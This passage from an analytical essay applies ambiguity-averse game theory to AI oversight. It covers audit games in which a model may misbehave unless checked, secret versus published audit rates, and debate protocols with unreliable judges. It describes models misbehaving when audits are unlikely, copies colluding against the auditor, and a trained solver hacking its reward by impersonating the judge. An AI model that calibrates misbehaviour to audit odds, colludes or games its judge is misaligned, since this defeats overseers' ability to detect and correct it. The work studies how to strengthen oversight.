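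Experiments with people suggest that the unaudited equilibrium may be uncommon. Klibanoff cites experiments by Camerer and Karjalainen in which 40% to 65% of participants showed some aversion to uncertainty in games, though it was often only slight. When the model's doubt is below 0.25 and the auditor's is below 0.8, the ranges in the Dow–Werlang equilibrium with contaminated beliefs also satisfy Lo's condition, so the choice between the two makes no difference. The choice matters when the model has very little idea what its auditor will do.

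The best concept for an oversight problem therefore depends mainly on what the players know about each other:

| Oversight situation | Suitable concept | Result in the original audit game |
|---|---|---|
| Model and auditor have long experience of each other and stable behaviour | Nash | 25% audits, 80% good behaviour |
| Model meets an unfamiliar auditor and doesn't know what it expects | Dow–Werlang, or Klibanoff's stricter version if the auditor is known to be rational | Good behaviour without audits is possible if the model's doubt is at least 0.25 |
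| Each knows the other's payoffs and expectations, but not which best response it will choose | Lo | Audits up to 25%, good behaviour up to 80% |
| Overseer or model can act on a device with deliberately unknown odds | Ellsberg | Same ranges as Lo |
| Auditor's policy depends on its type, and the type is unknown | Kajii and Ui | Depends on the possible types and the updating rule |
| Costs or gains are known only within limits | Robust game | 70% good behaviour if a check may cost 0.1 to 0.3 |
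| A player has no basis for any prediction | Maximin strategies | Model behaves, auditor never checks |

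## Auditor against model: when an unknown audit rate deters

An overseer partly decides which of these situations it is in by choosing how much to tell the model about its audits. It can publicly commit to an audit rate, or it can say nothing. Economists have usually recommended publishing the rate, since a credible promise of frequent audits deters cheating. Yet most insurers reveal very little about how they look for fraud. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has gone to court to keep its audit procedures secret (Lang 2012, *Contracting in the Presence of Uncertainty*). One explanation is that silence deters people who dislike unknown odds. The insurance results below are published, and the versions for AI audits are direct calculations.

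### How silence lowers the threshold

Lang and Wambach (2008), in *The fog of fraud*, consider a customer who pays a premium P for insurance cover worth q. If no loss occurs, the customer can claim one anyway. The insurer audits a fraction p of claims, and an audit always exposes a false one. The customer then receives nothing and pays a fine M. If u is the customer's utility, honesty after a year without a loss gives u(−P). With a public audit rate, a false claim has the same expected utility when p equals

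p′ = [u(q − P) − u(−P)] / [u(q − P) − u(−P − M)].

The numerator is the gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference in payoff between escaping and getting caught. So p′ is the deterrence threshold, which we wrote earlier as G / L.

If the insurer says nothing, the customer has only an estimate p, with doubt A, and considers rates from (1 − A)p to (1 − A)p + A. A maxmin customer acts on the highest of these, and is therefore honest if

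p ≥ (p′ − A) / (1 − A).

In the audit game, p′ is 0.25. With A = 0.1, the model behaves once its estimate of the audit rate reaches 0.15 / 0.9, or about 0.167, so the auditor can check a third fewer answers. The threshold falls by A(1 − p′) / (1 − A), so keeping the audit rate secret reduces the required checks most when cheating is only mildly tempting. If p′ were 0.6, the same value of A would lower the threshold only to 0.556.

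The saving depends on the model's estimate being roughly right. If the auditor checks 30% of answers but the model guesses 10%, the highest rate it considers is 19%. It then misbehaves, although publishing the true rate would have deterred it. People often make errors of this size. Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2016) note that most taxpayers don't know how likely an audit is, and that their guesses are often wrong by a factor of ten.

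The model's attitude to ambiguity matters too. Lang and Wambach obtain the same result under the smooth rule, provided that the possible rates average to the true one. But under the rule that mixes worst and best cases, with weight α on the worst, a model acts as if the audit rate were (1 − A)p + αA. When the estimate p equals the threshold p′, this rate is above the threshold only if α is greater than p′. In the audit game, not announcing the rate therefore strengthens deterrence for any α above 0.25. With a threshold of 0.6, not announcing it would weaken deterrence for the mildly averse player considered earlier, with α = 0.55.

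### Audits without a promise

These calculations hold the audit rate fixed, but an auditor that hasn't committed to a rate will adjust it. Lang and Wambach assume that insurers have either low or high audit costs. Customers know how each type of insurer behaves and are uncertain only about which type they have. Customers also differ in how averse they are to ambiguity.

An insurer that has not committed to an audit rate audits only if it expects to recover at least the cost of the audit. Some cheating must therefore remain, as in the Nash equilibrium of the audit game, however ambiguity-averse the customers are.

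Ambiguity aversion can deter some models even when the average audit rate is too low to deter a model that relies on that average. Suppose an auditor gains 1 per catch, and one auditor in five loses 0.1 per check while the rest lose more. An auditor checks every answer if the misbehaviour rate is above its loss per check, and none if the rate is below it. If only the first group checks, the average audit rate is at most 20%, below the 25% needed for deterrence. Now suppose the models' doubt A about which auditor they face is spread evenly from 0 to 0.25. A model with doubt A acts as if the audit rate were 0.2(1 − A) + A, which reaches 0.25 at A = 0.0625. Models with less doubt than this misbehave, and they make up a quarter of the total.

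| Cost of a check for the other auditors | Misbehaviour without ambiguity aversion | Misbehaviour with it | Average audit rate without it | Average audit rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 25% | 21% |

When the high-cost auditors' cost is 1.2, they never check, and the low-cost auditors always do. Aversion can't make any auditor check less, so it only improves the models' behaviour. At a cost of 0.2, the high-cost auditors are indifferent between checking and not checking. As models become more cautious, these auditors check less until the misbehaviour rate returns to 20%, so aversion only reduces the number of audits. The same adjustment produced the paradox of penalties. At a cost of 0.5, the high-cost auditors would do some checking if the models were not averse. Aversion makes these auditors stop, and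 both the audit rate and the misbehaviour rate fall.

Lang proves a general result for insurance, that for given costs, ambiguity aversion lowers either fraud or audits and leaves the other unchanged, unless it moves the market from one kind of equilibrium to another. If audits are too expensive for every insurer, ambiguity aversion has no effect, because nobody audits and everyone cheats.

### When a promise is better

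A credible promise to check 25% of answers would end misbehaviour in all three rows of the table. Ambiguity aversion reduces misbehaviour when the auditor can't make such a promise, but by less than the promise would.

Committing to an audit rate is powerful because it deters false claims, which leaves few claims to audit. Suppose one customer in ten has a loss and deterrence requires the insurer to audit half of all claims. For every 20 customers, an insurer that commits to this rate audits one of the two honest claims and prevents false claims by the other 18 customers, so auditing is worthwhile even if an audit costs 18 times as much as a claim. Without a commitment, an insurer that keeps a fine worth half the claim stops auditing once an audit costs 1.35 times the claim.

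Both types of insurer may still prefer silence, but for different reasons. An insurer with high audit costs hardly audits, and benefits from customers' fear that its costs might be low. An insurer with low audit costs audits everything and makes money from the fraud that remains. In Lang and Wambach's model, the low-cost insurer stays silent only if its audit cost is below a limit proportional to m, the part of the fine that it keeps. If m is zero, so is the limit, and a low-cost insurer always prefers to commit.

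This is a poor reason for an AI overseer to be silent. In the middle row of the table, a cheap auditor gains 0.25 from catches and spends 0.1 on checks, for a net gain of 0.15. A public promise would give it −0.025, so it prefers silence. For an overseer that wants few violations and low costs, the promise is clearly better, because it cuts the misbehaviour rate from 25% to zero and audit costs by three quarters. An auditor trained on a reward for catches therefore has an incentive to hide its audit rate and let some misbehaviour continue. The expensive auditor also prefers silence, but only because its payoff includes no penalty for missed violations. If the penalty were more than 0.5 per missed violation, it would prefer to commit.

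An overseer could also fix the audit rate in a program and keep the number secret. At a rate of 0.167, every model with a correct estimate and a doubt of at least 0.1 behaves, and the overseer saves a third of its audits. If each audit costs 0.2, this saves only 0.017 per answer. If a missed violation costs 4, as in an earlier example, the loss exceeds the saving once about 0.5% of models lack this doubt and misbehave. A secret rate below the threshold makes sense only if audits are expensive compared with violations or the overseer has very good evidence about the models' attitudes.

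Not announcing the audit rate is more attractive when the auditor has another reason to check. Lang and Wambach extend their model to include customers whom no audit rate deters. An insurer with many of these customers audits every claim, while one with few may audit none. The insurer knows how many it has, but ordinary customers don't, so they are honest if they are ambiguity-averse enough. The average audit rate can then be lower than the rate the insurer would have to promise publicly to deter them.

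The audit game works the same way. Suppose 40% of models in one group out of five misbehave whatever the auditor does, compared with 5% in the other four groups. If each check lowers the auditor's payoff by 0.2, the auditor checks everything in the bad group and nothing elsewhere, without having promised to. An ordinary model that doesn't know its group behaves if its doubt is at least 0.0625. The average audit rate is 20% instead of 25%, but the auditor misses the 5% that misbehave in the good groups.

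The published version of *The fog of fraud* (Lang and Wambach, 2013) adds that competition does not necessarily force insurers to disclose their audits. Lang gives conditions under which customers are better off without disclosure, because insurers with lower total costs can offer better contracts. Customers of an AI auditor that doesn't disclose its audits may not benefit in this way, since they suffer from the violations it misses.

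### One audit for two models

Unknown audit odds can deter both of two models when no published rate can. Suppose an overseer can audit exactly one of the models in each round, and the bonus for misbehaving rises from 0.5 to 1.2. Misbehaving is then worth 2.2 − 2a, where a is the chance of an audit, so each model behaves only if its chance is at least 0.6. Known odds can't deter both models, because their chances add up to 1. If one model's chance is 0.6, the other's is 0.4 and it gains 0.4 by misbehaving, while at even odds both misbehave.

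Now suppose the models know only that the first one's chance of being audited lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which puts the second one's chance in the same range. Each maxmin model acts as if its own chance were 0.6, so neither expects to gain by misbehaving, and both behave. (At exactly 0.6 they are indifferent, but a slightly wider range makes them prefer to behave.) As with the two prisoners in Lo's example, the two models act on different worst cases.

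In general, for models with thresholds t₁ and t₂, a range from P₀ to P₁ for the first model's chance of being audited deters both when P₁ is at least t₁ and 1 − P₀ is at least t₂. The range must therefore be at least t₁ + t₂ − 1 wide, which is 0.2 here. The effect grows with the number of models. One audit among ten models with a threshold of 0.25 can deter only four of them when the odds are known. If each model estimates its chance at 0.1 and has a doubt of 1/6, it acts as if the chance were 0.25, and all ten behave.

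The idea comes from a peace negotiation that Joseph Greenberg described in 2000. Countries A and B each choose war or peace. If there is a war, a superpower, C, punishes one of them without knowing who started it. Sass, in her work with Riedel, uses these payoffs for A, B and C:

| Choices of A and B | C punishes A | C punishes B |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses war | 0, 9, 1 | 9, 0, 0 |
| A chooses peace, B chooses war | 3, 9, 0 | 6, 0, 1 |
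| Both choose peace | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |

Suppose C would punish A with a known probability p. If B chooses peace, A expects 9(1 − p) from war and 4 from peace, so A chooses peace only if p is at least 5/9. If A chooses peace, B expects 9p from war, so B chooses peace only if p is at most 4/9. No p satisfies both conditions. In the only Nash equilibrium, B chooses war, A chooses war half the time, and C punishes each country with probability 1/2. War is certain, and the expected payoffs to A, B and C are 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5.

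If C instead uses a device with unknown odds, and the range for p extends below 4/9 and above 5/9, A and B each fear being the more likely target. Both choose peace, which is an Ellsberg equilibrium. It mainly benefits C, the superpower, whose payoff rises from 0.5 to 4, while A and B each get slightly less than in the war equilibrium.

Greenberg had in mind the talks between Egypt and Israel after the 1973 war, which the United States mediated. Henry Kissinger's memoirs suggest that both sides feared punishment if the talks collapsed. Sass treats this as first evidence that Ellsberg equilibria may describe some real events better than Nash equilibria do. The evidence is fairly weak because, as she also notes, several equilibrium concepts without ambiguity allow peace too. Each country might have been convinced that it would be blamed, and as long as there was no war, neither would have learned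 otherwise.

### What would keep the odds unknown

The superpower gets a payoff of 4 whatever it plans to do, so it has no reason either to keep the ambiguity or to give it up. It also never has to act, since it punishes only after a war. An auditor is in a harder position because it has to check one of the models in every round, and its choices leave a record. If it comes to suspect the first model even slightly more than the second, it does better by always checking the first, and the second will misbehave if it realises this.

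One solution is to take the choice away from the auditor. An outside body could prepare an urn like the one described earlier, with the first model's name on between 40 and 60 of its 100 balls, and let the auditor draw from it. Ambiguity can also come from private information. If the auditor checks whichever model looks worse on evidence that the models can't see, neither model knows its chances of being checked, and the auditor has a good reason for every choice. Similarly, in the insurance model, customers' doubt comes from real differences in cost.

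Neither solution works if the two models are copies that care about their joint reward. One of them is certain to be audited, so together they gain 2.4 by misbehaving and lose 2, regardless of each model's chance of being audited.

### Evidence from auditors and taxpayers

Experiments with people provide some support for openness. Utah State University's *New Study Finds Audit "Signals" Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* (2025) describes a 2025 study by Chez Sealy and Chad Simon in which managers considered fraud less risky when auditors seemed to be repeating last year's steps. Managers were less likely to commit fraud when they knew that the auditors were thinking about management's incentives, or even about how management would react to the audit. Such signals may be particularly useful when managers have little experience with the audit team, and a model with an unfamiliar overseer is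 in the same position.

Managers learned from the signal how the auditors think, but not what they would check. In the University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand*, Sealy attributes the effect to this uncertainty and imagines a manager thinking "I don't know exactly what they're going to do but that's scary". The study therefore supports disclosing the auditor's skill, but offers little evidence on publishing an audit rate.

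The signal also led managers who still chose fraud to put more effort into hiding it. If better concealment let a fifth of violations pass a check in the audit game, the deterrence threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.25 / 0.8, or about 0.31, so an overseer that advertises its skill may need to check more often.

Taxpayers can know the audit rule without knowing their chance of being audited. In the experiments in *Can strategic uncertainty help deter tax evasion?*, participants under a "bounded" rule knew the maximum number of audits, but their chance of an audit depended on what other taxpayers did. For instance, an authority that audits up to two suspicious returns will catch a lone evader but only two of eight. The bounded rule deterred evasion more effectively when participants were more uncertain about the others. This uncertainty comes from the other taxpayers, so the authority doesn't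 need to hide anything. An AI overseer could similarly publish its audit budget and its rule for choosing which answers to audit, and leave each model unsure how many others will look suspicious.

Older laboratory work also suggests that the effect of uncertainty depends on the setting. James Alm and colleagues reported in 1992 that uncertainty about audits raised compliance when evasion had no effect on public spending. Spicer and Thomas found in 1982 that evasion responded less to the audit probability when taxpayers had vaguer information about it. Doubling a secret audit rate may therefore have little effect on behaviour. Beliefs about a secret rate can also shift in an unhelpful direction. Kasper (2022) found in *Tax compliance after an audit* that taxpayers thought another audit less likely after a random one.

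These results are about people, and language models may respond to ambiguity differently. No published experiment appears to compare the effects of secret and disclosed audit rates on language models.

### Publishing a rate that works

Committing publicly to an audit rate also has weaknesses. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, a principal, such as a benefits agency, commits to a public audit probability for each kind of claim, and the agents then play whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. In one example, half the agents are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An agent who falsely claims the higher payment loses 4 if audited, and each audit costs the principal 1. If the principal audits a share p of the higher claims, an agent entitled to 1 expects 2 − 4p from a false claim and 1 from an honest one, so the deterrence threshold is p = 0.25, as in the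 audit game.

At an audit rate of exactly 0.25, the agents entitled to 1 are indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium they all lie. With the paper's payoffs, the principal then gets 0.25 per agent. Just above that rate they all tell the truth, and the principal gets almost 1.875 per agent. Lowering the rate toward 0.25 raises the principal's payoff, but at 0.25 the principal can lose most of it, so no rate is optimal. The paper's algorithm finds a policy whose payoff is as close to the upper limit as the principal likes.

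The same fragility affects most games in which a leader commits to a random strategy. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that if the leader's payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the best commitment is either not random or unstable. A commitment is unstable if the follower has another reply that is equally good for the follower but worse for the leader. They also warn that staying just clear of such a point may not be enough if the follower sometimes makes small mistakes. In the audit game, a model loses only 0.02 by misbehaving when the published audit rate is 26%. At 30% it loses 0.1, and the extra checks reduce the auditor's payoff by less than 0.01 per answer.

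The margin needs to be larger if the model learns the rate from a record instead of an announcement. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies followers who see a limited number of the leader's past actions and treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. It finds that in most games that are not zero-sum, even slight uncertainty of this kind spoils the leader's best random commitment. Suppose a model has seen which of 100 answers an auditor checked, and misbehaves if fewer than 25 were. The probability that it misbehaves is about 46% if the true audit rate is 25%, and about 11% if the true rate is 30%.

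Muthukumar and Sahai also prove that a leader can gain only a little by misleading such followers about its commitment. This result seems to conflict with the insurance model, but the followers in their model act on a single estimate. An ambiguity-averse follower would take into account that the record is short, which makes a limited record more useful to the leader.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* has two further results that favour publishing audit rates. First, under certain conditions, including that no single agent can noticeably change the overall pattern of claims, a principal gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the claims, so a fixed public schedule is as good as a flexible one. Second, once the principal has committed, higher penalties or cheaper audits can never make it worse off. This guarantee holds even if the agents aren't ambiguity averse, because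 they know the audit probabilities. That is probably the best argument for publishing when an overseer knows the model's payoffs but not its attitude to ambiguity.

### What secrecy costs

If an overseer says nothing about its audit rate, people outside can't tell whether a clean record means the model behaved or nobody looked. The unaudited equilibrium described earlier looks the same to them as an auditor never checking a model that always misbehaves. The auditor also has a reason to let its checks lapse, and secrecy would hide the lapse from the people who could object. The IRS has described "the uncertainty in the minds of the taxpayers" as one of its tools, but the court cases Lang mentions arose because members of the public wanted to see how the agency used its powers. He adds that insurers' secrecy has left researchers with very little data on fraud.

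Audits also produce information, which an auditor loses if it relies only on the threat of an audit. If it checks a random 260 of 1,000 answers and finds no violations, it can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1.2%. With 167 checks, the limit is 1.8%. With no checks, it learns nothing about the violation rate and wouldn't notice if an update removed the ambiguity aversion that kept the model honest.

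An overseer can avoid much of this drawback by disclosing its rate in confidence to a regulator or other outside body. Lang and Wambach mention verification by an industry association as a way to make promises credible, and such a body could also confirm that secret audits take place. The overseer could also publish each period's rate after the period ends, although models that see these figures would gradually learn what to expect.

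The overseer can also publish a minimum audit rate and keep the exact rate unknown. Suppose it promises to check at least 26% of answers and says the true rate may be as high as 40%. Even a model that assumes the lowest rate then loses by misbehaving, as long as the bonus for misbehaving is below 0.52. A maxmin model acts as if the rate were 40%, and behaves for any bonus up to 0.8. The public minimum deters the model if the overseer has estimated the bonus correctly, and the ambiguity above the minimum gives some protection if the bonus is larger than expected.

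## Debate: doubt about the opponent and doubt about the judge

An unknown audit rate can change how often a model misbehaves because the interests of the model and its auditor are only partly opposed. Most debate protocols, however, are zero-sum, and in a zero-sum debate, doubt about the opponent does not change what either debater can expect to win. Doubt about the judge does, and it can make either an honest or a dishonest debater give up.

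The protocols, their guarantees and the experiments below are published. The examples with ambiguity-averse debaters and judges are direct calculations.

### What debate protocols guarantee

In the original debate protocol of Irving, Christiano and Amodei, one model, the prover, answers a question and splits its answer into smaller claims. The other model, the critic, picks a claim it thinks is false, and the prover splits that claim. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check. Irving and his co-authors proved that if both models play optimally, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that need a manageable amount of memory but may take far too long for the judge to solve alone. The judge has no stake in the result, and Overman and Bayati contrast this passive role with the human's role in their own oversight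 game.

The judge may have to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a prover that writes out every step of a computation and a critic that points to one faulty step. If a circuit with s logic gates can do the computation, the judge needs to read only log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million gates. The result assumes all-powerful debaters.

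Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest prover can exploit this. Suppose it claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. The prover divides the possible factors into ranges and claims separately that each range contains no factor. A quick test tells both debaters that the number isn't prime, so one of the claims must be false. But the critic can't tell which one without factoring the number, which may be infeasible. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, avoids it by making the debaters write out the whole argument, which gives up much of the efficiency of debate.

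Prover–estimator debate keeps the argument short by giving the second debater, the estimator, an easier job. The estimator only assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If one of q claims is false and neither debater can find it, the estimator gives each claim a 1/q chance of being false. The prover then can't find a probability that is clearly wrong, so it earns almost nothing.

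Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where the prover commits first, it answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. The result requires the prover to know the answers to the claims in its own argument. It also requires stability, meaning that if each claim has at most a small chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ times that chance. Both conditions must hold on almost every question. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and three levels of claims, each condition may fail on at most one question in 25,600. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

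*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same kind of problem. In its example, a prover argues that most published papers in a field support a claim, and says that two thirds of them do. If the majority is actually on the other side, the prover must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic that picks at random from the supposed supporters therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a misdescribed paper, which corresponds to ρ = 4. If the prover instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one mistake could overturn the conclusion, so the critic can win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

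With d levels of claims, one run of this protocol catches a false answer with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64, so 191 runs catch a false answer with at least 95% probability. If each claim rested on 99 others, checking every claim would take 970,299 judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only query human judgement as a black box.

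| Protocol | Play that the guarantee assumes | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Original recursive debate | Optimal play by both debaters | Unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Honest debater can win against any opponent | Debaters write out the whole argument |
| Prover–estimator debate | Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover leading | Stable arguments; correct on average over questions |
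| Protocol of Li and colleagues | Honesty is a dominant strategy, best whatever the opponent does | Stable arguments; many runs |

These guarantees leave some problems open. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people may come more from facts it has learned than from computing power, so a theory of debate should be mainly about learning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that even honest debaters can disclose information the overseer would rather keep out of the transcript.

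### Why doubt about the opponent changes no value

UK AISI asks whether debaters with other kinds of bounded rationality would reach different equilibria. If the debaters are maxmin players who are uncertain only about each other, their strategies may change but their payoffs can't.

Let u(p, q) be the prover's expected payoff when it plays p and the critic plays q, so that the critic's payoff is −u(p, q). Every finite zero-sum game has a value v. The prover has a maximin strategy that guarantees it at least v, and the critic has one that guarantees it at least −v. Suppose each debater has a set of priors about the other's strategy. Let W₁ and W₂ be the highest worst-case payoffs the prover and the critic can achieve over these sets.

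A guarantee against every strategy is also a guarantee against the strategies in a set. Therefore

W₁ ≥ v and W₂ ≥ −v, so W₁ + W₂ ≥ 0.

Suppose the debaters actually play p* and q*, which are best responses to their sets, and each set contains the other's actual strategy. A worst case can't be better than what actually happens, so

W₁ ≤ u(p*, q*) and W₂ ≤ −u(p*, q*), so W₁ + W₂ ≤ 0.

Both conditions can hold only if W₁ = v, W₂ = −v and u(p*, q*) = v, however wide the sets are. The same proof works when the payoffs add up to 1 instead of 0, as they do when each debater's payoff is its chance of winning. The proof requires that the debaters can randomise and that they value randomising as a hedge.

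The proof fixes the payoffs but not the strategies. In matching pennies, suppose the matcher thinks its opponent shows heads with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and the mismatcher thinks the matcher shows heads with a probability between 0.5 and 1. Then always showing heads is a best response for the matcher, and tossing a fair coin is a best response for the mismatcher. Both expect 0, as in the Nash equilibrium, although the mismatcher could win every round by showing tails. In a debate, an opponent might similarly leave a prover's bad argument standing when it could have refuted it. The share of correct answers could therefore fall even though the payoffs stay the same.

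The protocol of Li and colleagues largely avoids this danger because neither player has to predict the other. An honest prover wins against any critic, and a critic that follows the protocol is very likely to beat any false answer over enough runs.

Prover–estimator debate is more exposed to doubt. Its theorem gives the estimator a good reply to every prover strategy, but the reply depends on that strategy, so the theorem doesn't cover an estimator that has to act without knowing which prover it faces. Similarly, in matching pennies, heads and tails each have a winning reply, but no single reply wins against both. A randomising estimator could have a guarantee against all provers, but only if there is also a good reply to every random mixture of prover strategies.

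### How reliable judges are

The proof uses the same function u for both debaters, so it assumes they agree on how the judge will respond to any pair of arguments. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) called for research on how gracefully debate fails as the judge departs from the ideal. Judges differed a great deal in recent experiments, so debaters have good reason to be unsure about them.

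Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solutions. The solver's reward was r, the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the reward was based on the true answers.

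Debate had a larger effect after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak. But the critic could fool the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length.

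Debate doesn't help every judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people and language models on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, and panels that used weighted voting improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. Hearing a single expert argue for one answer didn't help. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% as a judge, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate raised a balanced accuracy score by 7 to 16 points in three of five tests on programming and puzzles, but didn't help in the other two.

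A judge can also reach the wrong verdict after a good debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 wrong verdicts on a logic task and traced 11 of them to the judge's own logical errors, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Rhetorical devices such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study used only versions that had swayed at least one language model, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have a smaller effect.

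### When the debaters doubt the judge

Suppose the winner of a debate gets 1 and the loser 0, and the debaters know only that the judge sides with the honest one with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. In the worst case, the honest debater wins with probability 0.6 and the dishonest one with probability 0.2. These worst cases add up to only 0.8, although the debaters' actual chances of winning always add up to 1. The sum falls short because the honest debater's worst case is a judge who sides with honesty 60% of the time, while the dishonest debater's is one who does so 80% of the time.

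Suppose a debater can also concede for a guaranteed payoff of 0.25, with the other 0.75 going to its opponent. An ambiguity-averse dishonest debater values arguing at its worst case, 0.2, so it concedes. If it used the midpoint of the range, 0.3, it would argue. The honest debater argues in either case, because its worst-case payoff from arguing is 0.6.

If both ranges widen to 0.2 to 0.8, an ambiguity-averse honest debater also values arguing at 0.2, so it too concedes if it thinks its opponent might keep arguing. If both concede, the overseer gets no answer.

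A payment for conceding separates the two debaters if it lies between their worst-case chances of winning. If the honest side's chance of winning ranges from m − w to m + w, the payment must be above 1 − m − w and below m − w. These limits are 2m − 1 apart, whatever the value of w. If the judge is known to be right 70% of the time, any payment between 0.3 and 0.7 works. If the judge's accuracy is only known to be between 60% and 80%, the limits are 0.2 and 0.6. Ambiguity lets the overseer pay less for a concession, but it doesn't make the debaters easier to separate. A payment of 0.35 works in both cases and also works on debaters that aren't ambiguity averse, so it is a safer choice than 0.25.

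In the wider range, the midpoint falls to 0.5 and the gap closes, so no payment can separate the debaters. The low end of the honest side's range keeps the honest debater arguing, while the high end discourages the dishonest one. An overseer should therefore make the judge's minimum reliability as clear as possible, for example by publishing test results, and can leave the maximum unknown. If the debaters know that honesty wins at least 60% of the time and might win 95%, the dishonest side's worst case is a 5% chance of winning. A judge that merely seems erratic instead discourages the honest debater, who comes to doubt that the truth will win.

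Debaters may also be unsure whether they are right. Consider one that gives its own answer a probability t of being correct, where t is below 1/2. With the original range of 0.6 to 0.8, its worst case is a judge that is right 80% of the time, and arguing is worth

0.8t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.6t.

With a reward of 0.25 for conceding, the debater concedes only if t is below 1/12, or about 8%. With a reward of 0.5, it concedes whenever it estimates that its answer is more likely wrong than right. But 0.5 is only 0.1 below what an honest debater can guarantee itself by arguing, so a model would have little reason to find the correct answer.

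### Would debaters concede?

Language models may be too confident for this to work. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy motions and privately state their chances of winning. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of debates, both sides ended up claiming a chance above 75%. Even models told at the start that their chance was 50% ended at 57.1%. Two pessimists would state chances that add up to less than 100%, but these models' chances typically added up to more. Stated confidence may not predict what a model would do when offered a payment, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. Still, a debater that acted on an estimate of 83% would refuse every payment considered here.

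Training also seems to discourage conceding. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Its reward would lead one to expect this, since a critic that concedes gets only the votes the judge withholds from the solver. In preliminary experiments, allowing draws did no better than training without a critic. The researchers don't report testing a fixed reward for conceding.

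Criminal trials offer a closer parallel. The legal scholars Segal and Stein argue that defendants dislike the unknown odds of a jury trial, and that prosecutors can exploit this to force them into harsh plea bargains. Prosecutors take part in so many trials that they care only about their overall conviction rate. Daughety and Reinganum (2014) model the bargaining as a game in *Informal Sanctions on Prosecutors and Defendants and the Disposition of Criminal Cases*. In their basic version, guilty defendants sometimes accept a plea offer and innocent ones never do. If some defendants are averse enough to risk or ambiguity, some innocent ones accept too. An AI model that has had thousands of debates before the same judge is more like the prosecutor than the defendant, so doubt about the judge should matter most when the judge is new to the model.

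### A judge who cannot tell whether an argument is sound

The judge may face ambiguity as well. Suppose a prover gives a long argument, and the critic says there must be a flaw in it but admits to not having found one. An honest critic would say this about an obfuscated argument, but a dishonest critic could say it about a sound one, so the judge learns nothing from the statement about which kind of argument it is.

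Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 to the judge, a wrong verdict −3 and a withheld verdict 0. If the argument is sound with probability s, accepting it is worth s − 3(1 − s) = 4s − 3, and rejecting it is worth 1 − 4s. A maxmin judge accepts only if every probability it considers possible is above 0.75, and rejects only if every one is below 0.25. Otherwise it withholds the verdict. For example, if s could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, accepting is worth −0.6 in the worst case, so the maxmin judge withholds the verdict, while a judge that used the midpoint, 0.8, would accept.

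Tossing a coin to choose the verdict would remove the ambiguity, but its expected payoff would be (1 − 3)/2 = −1 whatever s is. Withholding, with a payoff of 0, is better as long as a wrong verdict loses more than a correct one gains. If a wrong verdict lost less than that, the coin's expected payoff would be above 0, and the judge would never need to withhold.

Whether checks can settle the matter depends on how stable the argument is. Suppose the judge initially puts s between 0.5 and 0.9, and the argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false if the argument is flawed. Fifty random checks would miss that step 95% of the time, so finding no error only changes the range to about 0.51 to 0.90. The judge would have to check 667 steps without finding an error before the low end passed 0.75. If a false conclusion instead requires at least a quarter of the claims to be false, as in the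 example with the published papers, four clean checks are enough.

An ambiguity-averse judge should therefore withhold a verdict when a wrong one would do serious harm, the argument depends on every step, and the judge can check only a small fraction of the steps. Under this rule, the judge will also withhold a verdict on some correct arguments, such as a long proof that nobody has fully checked.

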